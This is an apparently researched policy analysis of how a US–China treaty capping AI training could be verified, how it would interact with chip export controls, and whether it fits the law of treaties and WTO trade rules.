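Officials would know where large data centres were, but 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in under two days. Monthly visits would probably miss it, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

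Scher and colleagues think the limit on unregistered clusters may have to fall to eight chips. That would double the time the largest unregistered cluster needed, but officials would have to find many more owners.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now will achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today:

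10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴

That is nearly twice the computation that went into OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After two years, 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore achieve what takes between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 28 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Their data end in 2023, and AI systems have since taken over part of the work of AI research, so the current rate could lie outside that range.

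The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink too. If efficiency tripled each year, about five chips could do after one year what sixteen do now, and about two could do it after two years. Officials would soon be registering individual workstations and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

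The register of chips would therefore lose much of its value within a few years if the draft's ban on research failed.

### Finding the chips

Officials would begin with owners' declarations and compare them with the sales records of chipmakers, server companies and distributors. The main gap is smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

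A site with 10,000 H100s would be hard to hide. Each chip uses about 700 watts, so together they need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants also use a lot of power, so inspectors might visit them to check for hidden chips.

States can do some of this checking without permission, using satellites, intercepted signals and similar methods, known in arms control treaties as "national technical means". Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

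For smaller sites, officials would depend on paperwork, interviews with technicians, and tip-offs. If these pointed to a hidden cluster, another party could ask for a challenge inspection. The draft allows at most 20 a year in each country, and both the host and the country making the request must approve the inspectors. A host could therefore delay an inspection by rejecting every proposed inspector, even after the Executive Council had agreed to it.

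### Seeing what the chips compute

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. During large training runs, groups of chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model's weights, but they need to exchange far less to answer users' questions. One option is therefore to cap the speed of the connections between chips, leaving enough for inference but making large-scale training very slow. This would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes they will.

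If the owner kept a record of everything the chips did, inspectors could also rerun random pieces of that work on a computer both sides trusted. If 1% of the pieces were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But sampling cannot reveal work that the owner left out of the record.

Inspectors could look for unrecorded computation by using power meters to estimate the chips' total computation and comparing it with the record. The estimate would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If inspectors could not account for 5% of that, the owner could use that 5% to complete a forbidden run in a little over three weeks.

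The most direct way to check compliance would be a meter inside each chip. H100s already have counters that record operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes them as weak protection against an owner determined to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and owners can access them through the chip's own software. China would also have reason to suspect a meter designed by an American company, especially if the meter could also switch the chip off.

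### Detecting forbidden research

Research leaves fewer physical traces than training. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly interview many of them and notice if a group disappeared into a military institute. They would be much less likely to notice a few people testing a new approach on ordinary computers.

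In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who co-wrote the draft, called checking a research ban "pretty hard" and one of the weak points in the plan.

Whistleblowers might help, since people working on a secret project might fear what they were building. Baker and colleagues think programmes to protect and encourage them could start soon. They think the programmes' success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. A project with 500 engineers offers many more chances of a leak than one with five.

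### What is ready and what is not

The table combines assessments by Baker and colleagues, Ansari, and Scher and colleagues.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Where chips should be | Usable now, but owners can lie and smugglers evade records |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large data centres | Usable now |
| Visits by inspectors | What is at a known site | Usable now, if the host lets them in |
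| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Sensors and recorders outside chips | What chips compute | Not yet secure against a determined cheat |
| Meters inside chips | How much chips compute | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed. In one promising laboratory result, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody was trying to fool the software, and Ansari found no systematic test against people who were, so success in the laboratory may not be enough.

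Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the schedule. They judged that rules on what data centres compute could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. Under their plan, which would not depend on new chips, governments would install special-purpose checking devices in existing data centres. They would also build a jointly verified data centre where computers could examine sensitive records without revealing them to the other side.

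Recent experiments suggest that much of the work of checking compliance lies ahead. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used simulated power readings because its researchers had no real ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used a real Nvidia H200 chip and included training disguised as ordinary use. But a treaty would have to cover data centres with many thousands of chips, run by governments with time to practise deception.

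*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole data centre at its connection to the outside world. A device would make a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data going in and out. If inspectors later had doubts, the owner would have to show that the declared work matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would not need to trust the chips, but they would need to be sure there was no other way for data to get in or out.

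In August 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to test such methods and coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable data center". Until someone builds one, nobody will know how well the methods work together.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may do

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count the material, seal containers, and use cameras and sensors to monitor sites between visits. Scher and colleagues put the system at more than 700 declared facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. States that accept an additional protocol also let inspectors look for undeclared material outside the usual sites.

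*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of the agency's methods could be adapted for AI. Seals and cameras would transfer easily, since they could show that nobody had moved a chip or opened a server. The IAEA can also measure how enriched uranium is, but a chip looks the same whether it is answering a user's question or training a prohibited model.

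The IAEA's legal position is a less encouraging precedent. The NPT recognises the United States and China as nuclear powers, and they accept safeguards only on civilian facilities they choose to offer. The agency does not inspect their weapons programmes, whereas a superintelligence treaty would have to cover their military data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors more authority over the most powerful states. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection unless three-quarters of its 41-member executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The host cannot refuse, though it may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets.

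Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from this convention but reversed the voting rule. Stopping an inspection requires 31 council members to vote against it under the convention, but would require only one under the MIRI draft. Yet no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, though parties have accused one another of serious violations. Governments may be reluctant to make a formal accusation that could prove wrong, or to invite a request to inspect them in return.

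### What AI bodies could do

| Body | Are the United States and China both involved? | What it may do now | What it could do for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Inspect nuclear sites under agreements with states | Teach inspectors to use seals, cameras and inventories |
| OPCW | Yes | Inspect suspected chemical weapons sites at short notice | Provide a model for challenge inspections |
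| AI safety institutes | Not in the same network | Test models, mostly by agreement with developers | Supply methods and staff for testing models |
| EU AI Office | No | Demand documents and access to models offered in the EU | Check developers' reports in Europe |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, through individual members | Review existing research | Report on how fast algorithms are improving |

The AI safety institutes have the most relevant skills. They could test models trained within the treaty's limits and warn if smaller training runs were producing more dangerous abilities. But they can only test models that somebody shows them. Developers let the British institute test models before release, for example, but no law requires them to.

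The EU's AI Office is the strongest of the AI bodies because it can compel companies to answer. If a company claimed to have used 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the Office could ask for the records behind the figure, but it would still depend heavily on what the company gave it. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' own figures for training computation and had no independent technical way to check them.

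The UN panel could help the treaty's parties decide whether to lower their limits. If its members reported that training had become four times as efficient in a year, the parties would have a reason to do so. The panel could not investigate a suspected violation.

China is not in the institutes' network, so Beijing could easily dismiss the network's findings, which would make it a poor judge between the two powers. China could join, but a joint US–Chinese testing group would be simpler and could adopt the network's methods without the other members' approval. In either case, a different body would have to inspect the chips.

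### Would a treaty need a new body?

Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) studied who carries out inspections under existing agreements. Most commonly, the parties inspect each other, while other agreements create a new organisation or give the work to an existing one. The researchers favoured a three-layer hybrid for AI.

The United States and China could start by inspecting each other, much as Washington and Moscow did under their nuclear arms treaties. They would need trained inspectors and an agreed procedure, but not an international organisation. Mutual inspection would become awkward as other countries joined. India, for example, might not want American and Chinese officials in its data centres without a neutral body to handle complaints and protect its secrets, and it would have no inspectors of its own in American or Chinese data centres.

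Giving the whole task to the IAEA would save little beyond the cost of a new headquarters. The agency would still need a new mandate from its members and hundreds of specialists in chips and software. A dispute about AI could also damage its nuclear work, for instance if a state expelled all IAEA inspectors over an argument about a data centre.

A treaty with many parties would therefore probably need a new technical body, though it could be fairly small. It would keep the register of chips, receive declarations and coordinate inspections, and leave most model testing to the institutes. MIRI's proposed Coalition Technical Body would also rule on research and training methods.

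### The case against relying on verification

The strongest sceptical argument is that a ban on ASI needs near-perfect verification, which is impossible. A state that hid one nuclear weapon would still face rivals with many more, but if Scher and colleagues are right, a single hidden ASI could be fatal. Small projects are the most likely to escape notice, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous each year. A government that complied might give up its lead while another secretly kept a few hundred chips and a talented research team.

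More intrusive inspection would reduce that risk but increase the fear of spying. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warned that worries about access, security and relative advantage could undermine even talks on AI safety. It suggested that a shortage of bureaucratic capacity might be the more immediate obstacle.

Better technology might not settle arguments over how much inspection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered up to three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, pointed out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than figures from technical experts. The negotiators failed to agree, and that year's treaty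 left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks. An AI treaty reached in the same way might cover large data centres and omit small clusters and research.

Supporters of verification reply that no method has to work alone. A secret project facing three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of finding it, would have a 12.5% chance of escaping them all. Real checks would be less independent, because a government that controls the site may also control the staff and the paperwork. Baker and colleagues therefore want to combine technical checks with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, so that a cheat would have to defeat very different methods.

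Ansari argues that inspectors also don't need tamper-proof equipment if any tampering would be visible, as it is with the IAEA's seals. A broken seal would not show what the owner had done, but under the MIRI draft the chips would have to stay off if inspectors could no longer rule out forbidden work. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making states or companies expose their secrets.

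Scher adds that a country that cheated would have less to gain than in a nuclear arms race, because a misaligned ASI would kill its makers too. But this deters only leaders who believe it. A government that thought its own scientists could control ASI might see a secret project as the way to gain permanent superiority.

The reply is convincing for large training runs, where chips, power lines and staff are hard to conceal. It is much weaker for research by a small team, and no method ready now would solve that problem. IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Through joint trials, both governments would learn how much uncertainty remained before either had to decide whether to accept it.

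## How would a treaty affect controls on AI chips?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would jointly keep AI chips away from states that refused to join. The United States now uses export controls to keep the best chips away from China. These controls conflict with a joint treaty more directly than any other current policy, because one of the two main parties uses them to hold back the other.

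### What the United States controls

The current controls began in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them and says they are meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to less powerful chips, more kinds of chipmaking machine and more destinations, to stop China from getting around them through other countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added the fast memory that AI processors depend on.

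US export controls need allies' cooperation because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron make machines that advanced chip factories can hardly do without. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict exports under their own laws, and BIS apparently wrote part of its 2023 rules to match theirs. The US also has leverage over foreign chipmakers because their factories use American machines. In 2025 it withdrew an exemption that had let Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix freely send American equipment to their own plants in China. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) reported that SK Hynix made about 35% of its DRAM, a common kind of memory chip, in China.

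A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies to BIS for a licence. Officials normally start from a presumption of denial, so they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Much depends on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working in a 16-bit format:

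990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

### The H200 exception

Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to judge export license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, provided that their total processing performance was below 21,000. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a seller may ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

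The US approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. China then restricted imports to push its companies to use Chinese chips, and around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, without giving a reason. It still cannot sell its more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips there. Trump suggested that China might get Blackwell in two or three years, once it was no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

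### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips still seemed free to rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later starts renting them to such a company. Data centres that exceeded the threshold when the rule took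 effect have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

The rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, but not what anyone may train. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still train a substantial model. At full speed, 750 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days.

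The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice.

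The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reported that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

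### Taiwan's place in the supply of chips

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 and most other leading AI chips. It also made some advanced chips for Chinese designers, after checking for itself that the designs fell outside the American limits, until the new rule ended that option in November. TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders that use 16-nanometre or finer technology unless the customer gets an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Those customers can generally still order chips made with 28- and 40-nanometre technology, which is too old for most leading AI processors.

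An American regulation changed within days what a Taiwanese factory would make for Chinese customers. A treaty would need the same factory's cooperation, but it would give Beijing a say in the orders the factory received.

### China's minerals and the trade truce

China has export controls of its own. In December 2024, after the United States widened its chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths, metals used widely in electronics and defence. It tightened its controls again that October, after the United States extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends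 pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea in late October 2025. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and in exchange China suspended its October controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explained. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China also extended its pause on the mineral ban to 27 January.

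China can easily reverse these steps. Its exporters still need licences for the minerals and are barred from supplying them to the American military, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

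### What the MIRI draft would change

The table compares today's rules with those in the draft.

| Transaction | Now | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips for China | American licence, normally refused for the best chips | Normally allowed, into monitored facilities |
| AI chips for states outside the treaty | Often allowed, with American licences for some destinations | Normally refused by all members |
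| Chipmaking machines | American, Dutch and Japanese controls, mainly against China | American and Chinese consent for every sale |
| Moving AI chips within the United States | No export licence | 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval |

The United States could still stop a sale by vetoing the technical body's approval, but China would have the same veto. If the United States blocked a shipment of Nvidia chips to Shanghai, China could block the delivery of new chips to a data centre in Texas. Each would therefore have a strong reason to let the other's ordinary purchases through.

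The United States would gain a limit on China's training of AI models on any chips. Export controls do not stop China from training models on its own chips or on smuggled ones. The Indian Express described research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips despite the ban. China would also help police sales to third countries. In return, the United States would allow China far more computing power for running finished models, including military ones. The draft would not address the original purpose of the controls, which was to slow China's military.

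China would gain access to better chips and relief from the constant threat of new restrictions. But the draft's rules on chipmaking machines and chip research would take away much of its freedom to build an independent chip industry. The research limits would apply to American companies too, but because those companies are ahead, a freeze could leave China dependent on foreign suppliers for as long as the treaty lasted.

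Under the draft, China would withhold Huawei's chips from states that stayed out of the treaty, so Beijing would also have to defend a policy it has condemned. When the United States warned other countries in May 2025 against using certain Huawei AI chips, China's commerce ministry said the warning deprived those countries of their right to develop industries such as AI, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

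China could likewise redirect its mineral controls at states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues want controls on "chip manufacturing inputs" as well as chips, and that phrase is broad enough to include gallium. If the parties read it that way, China could deny such a state raw materials while the United States and its allies denied it chipmaking machines.

The treaty would be an awkward reversal for American allies. The Dutch government, which has restricted sales to China partly to support American policy, would need China's consent before ASML could sell a machine to TSMC. Taiwan would be in a worse position, because Beijing could hold up equipment for its most important industry, and the two powers could jointly limit how many chips it made. Taiwan could follow the treaty by special arrangement, as it does with nuclear safeguards, but it would have no vote on equipment sales or chip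 limits. A workable treaty would probably need to guarantee that neither power could single out Taiwan's factories.

### Existing records and staff

Whatever happens to the controls, the people and paperwork behind them could help track chips. To license an H200 sale, BIS collects the chip's specifications, the number sold in the United States and a list of remote users in China. American companies that receive chips in the five countries covered by the November rule must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). TSMC now examines its customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

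Inspectors could add up such records to estimate how many chips a country ought to declare. Licensing officers also know how to question an exporter and trace a shell company, skills that a new treaty body would otherwise have to teach its staff. The Commerce Department has done comparable work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, where its regulations helped make American companies comply. China's commerce ministry has similar experience from checking who will use the country's minerals and for what.

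These records have large gaps because export controls track goods only when they cross borders. American licences do not show where chips go within the United States, and neither they nor customs records cover Chinese chips sold to Chinese buyers. The November threshold of 750 H100s is also about 47 times the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. Even small errors would matter, since if officials lost track of 1% of the H200s in Hong Kong, those 6,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days.

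Companies might also object to the new use of their data. They gave it to a government that was trying to keep chips from China, and under the draft China would see what the technical body learned. Chinese companies, in turn, would worry that Washington would use the register to choose targets for sanctions if the treaty collapsed.

### Leverage or a reason for distrust?

One argument for keeping the controls is that they could help the United States obtain a treaty. If China cannot get enough chips to win a race, it gives up less by agreeing to a joint halt, and Washington can offer access to chips in return for inspections. Chris McGuire attributes September's modest results to China being close enough to believe it can catch up. That fits this argument, because a wider gap might weaken that belief.

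The 2025 truce is the best evidence that such trades are possible, since each government suspended one of its controls to get one of the other's removed. The Chinese commerce ministry's appeal for consultation also suggests that Beijing would bargain over the new rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

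Export controls are useful in a negotiation only if the US is willing to lift them. Bessent said in November that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, Mint reported, and he did not suggest trading the controls for limits on AI. He also remarked on a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200. China is keeping 600,000 approved chips waiting at its border, so it is unlikely to concede much for more of them. It would probably value Blackwell chips, chipmaking machines and access to TSMC more, but the US is least willing to offer those.

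The opposing argument is that the controls convince Beijing that any American proposal for limits is meant to preserve an American lead. Chinese officials do describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. The commerce ministry said in 2025 that Washington was using them to "restrain and suppress China". In November 2026 foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of targeting China's high-tech industry and of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

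American documents partly support that view. BIS justified the H200 rule by citing the need to maintain the United States' "technological superiority", and wrote that the conditions were intended to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A Chinese official who read these documents could reasonably suspect that a US-proposed training cap had the same purpose.

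The cap would also bind American companies, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead as a result. Their argument is reasonable for training but weaker for chips, where the draft's limits on research and machines could preserve the American advantage.

Still, in its official statements China complains about the controls as a trade matter and does not say that it would refuse a treaty because of them. A government that wanted concessions would complain anyway. The AI dialogue also remained scheduled after the November rule. Guo Shan of Hutong Research thought the chances of safety talks had probably fallen, but she blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and infighting in Washington that left Beijing unsure "who they can talk to".

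Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule. So he is well placed to offer concessions on one in exchange for concessions on the other, but Chinese negotiators may see him mainly as someone trying to cut off China's chip supply.

The two governments could test both arguments with a small exchange before attempting a treaty. Washington could license a few thousand Blackwell chips for one Chinese data centre if American inspectors could monitor it, and admit Chinese inspectors to a similar centre in the United States. If Beijing refused, the leverage would look weaker than its supporters think. If it accepted, each side would learn something about the other's intentions, and China would have gained only a few thousand chips.

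## Would a treaty be compatible with existing international law?

A treaty that limited only what its own members did would be compatible with nearly all existing international law. The MIRI draft also sets out what members may do to countries that don't join. Members might be able to justify refusing to sell those countries AI chips, though whether trade law permits this is quite debatable. Bombing a data centre in one of those countries would normally violate the UN Charter, even if the treaty allowed it.

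### The law of treaties

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which a UN conference adopted in 1969, sets the rules for making, combining and ending treaties. China joined in 1997. The United States signed it in April 1970 but never ratified it. France and India do not appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's list of parties.

Most of the rules apply to all four countries anyway as customary international law, meaning practices that states generally follow and regard as legally required. NOAA, the American oceans and weather agency, interprets treaties in its legal work and writes that the United States generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom. The State Department is a little more cautious and accepts "many of the provisions" as custom, according to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). American lawyers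 could therefore dispute a particular article, but they would struggle to dispute the basic ones.

The Convention applies only to agreements "governed by international law", according to the definition of a treaty quoted in ASIL's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*. That excludes non-binding texts such as the Bletchley Declaration and the OECD's principles, which cannot conflict in law with a treaty on ASI. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention are binding but mostly compatible with a training cap. Compatibility is harder to establish with the older rules on trade and the use of force.

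### When a new treaty meets an older one

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention covers successive treaties on the same subject. If every party to the old treaty has joined the new one, the old treaty applies only where it is compatible with the new one. If only some have joined, the new treaty governs relations among those that did, and the old one still governs their relations with the rest.

Suppose the United States, China and Brazil had agreed to sell each other chips, and the United States and China then joined a treaty that banned sales to countries outside it. The newer treaty would govern relations between the United States and China. But both would still be obliged to sell chips to Brazil, and under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they would be responsible for any refusal to do so. Lawyers might argue about whether a trade agreement and a treaty on ASI have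 the same subject, but the answer would make little difference to Brazil, because a state cannot cancel its obligations to one country by signing a treaty with another.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows some parties to a treaty to change it among themselves, provided that the treaty does not forbid this and the change does not affect the other parties' rights. The United States and China could use such an agreement to give up their own rights against each other, but not the rights of another party such as Brazil.

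### States that do not join

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a third state without its consent. A US–China treaty could not oblige France to stop Mistral from training a large model, or India to register its chips, unless that state expressly accepted the duty in writing, as Article 35 requires.

A treaty can give rights to countries outside it more easily than it can impose obligations on them. If the treaty entitled every country to a warning about a dangerous training run, then under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a non-party such as India would be presumed to accept that right unless it indicated otherwise. A treaty rule can also bind outsiders by becoming customary international law, but only if states in general come to treat it as law. A country that had objected from the start would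 normally be exempt.

Members have less protection than outsiders against amendments. An amendment to a multilateral treaty usually binds only the parties that accept it, but Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty provide otherwise, and the MIRI draft does. If Kenya joined, it would consent in advance to amendments that the United States and China had not yet written. That would be lawful, but parliaments that expect to approve each new obligation might refuse to ratify on those terms.

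### A clause on other agreements

Drafters can settle many overlaps with other treaties in advance, because Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty specify which text prevails. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, preserves states' duties under earlier bans on chemical and biological weapons. The MIRI draft has no such article. Its companion draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes with an admission that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

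A suitable clause could read:

1. Nothing in this Treaty affects the obligations of the Parties under the Charter of the United Nations.
2. Between the Parties, this Treaty prevails over any other agreement with which it is incompatible.
3. This Treaty does not release a Party from its obligations to a state that is not a Party. If a Party cannot meet both sets of obligations, it shall notify the Executive Council and seek a waiver or an amendment of the other agreement.

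The second paragraph would deal with most conflicts among members, such as one arising from a trade deal between China and Pakistan if both had joined. The third only gives members a procedure, because an agreement among themselves could not remove a non-member's rights.

The MIRI draft also has no article on how it would enter into force. Without one, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would require the consent of every state that negotiated the treaty. If forty governments took part in the talks, any of them could hold up the treaty by doing nothing. A short provision bringing the treaty into force once the United States and China have ratified it would avoid this.

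### Refusing to sell chips

The United States, China and most countries that might stay outside the treaty belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids export bans and requires members to treat one another equally. If treaty members refused to sell AI chips to India, they would break both rules unless an exception applied.

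The most relevant exception is GATT Article XXI, which lets a WTO member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fit one of three categories, listed by tralac, a South African trade law centre. The first covers nuclear materials. The second covers weapons and goods that supply a military, which might include chips for an army but probably not chips for a hospital. A ban on all AI chips would therefore have to fall under the third, which covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

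The WTO published its first panel ruling on Article XXI on 5 April 2019, and before then there was almost no case law on it (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). In that case, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, Ukraine complained that since January 2016 Russia had prevented it from sending goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail across the Ukraine–Russia border. Russia replied that national security was outside the WTO's remit, according to an extract from the ruling.

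The panel rejected that reply but decided the case in Russia's favour. It held that a panel must judge for itself whether an emergency exists, such as an armed conflict or a grave crisis between states. The government then decides what it needs to do, but it must act in good faith and its action must be plausibly linked to its security.

Later rulings show how a security defence can fail. In 2020 a panel considered a similar exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. They required an emergency about as serious as a war in its effect on international relations, and did not think a world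 surplus of steel was nearly that serious.

A ban on AI chips would probably pass the plausibility test, because training a powerful model takes a large number of them. An emergency in international relations would be harder to show. A panel might well find one if a country had announced a race to ASI and expelled inspectors. But the draft would deny chips to every non-member, including a country that had no frontier developer and was on good terms with both the United States and China. Members would have to argue that the danger of ASI is itself such an emergency, even where relations are friendly, and no panel has ruled on a danger of that kind.

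The draft's limits on ordinary chips would be even harder to defend. A phone processor made with 28-nanometre technology has little to do with training a frontier model. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the Russian case, argues that the panel's reasoning on plausibility was circular and that the panel should have applied a stricter test. A future panel that applied such a test might uphold the ban on AI chips and reject the one on phone processors.

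Members could improve their case by restricting less. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders keep renting monitored chips in member countries over the internet, which makes the ban look less like a punishment. They suggest that members could cut off this access too if necessary. The WTO's agreement on services would then apply, and it has its own security exception. *Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of university course materials from the Jean Monnet Program, notes that several WTO agreements have one modelled on Article XXI.

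Members could also sell chips to any outsider that accepted the same inspections as members. This would help them use another GATT exception, for measures that protect human life, because that exception does not allow arbitrary discrimination between countries. This arrangement would also suit Taiwan, which is a WTO member in its own right but could not easily join the treaty.

A WTO waiver would be the safest solution. In 2003 the WTO's members waived trade rules so that countries in the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars, could ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of members, though they normally decide by consensus. A coalition that already included most of the world could perhaps get one for AI chips.

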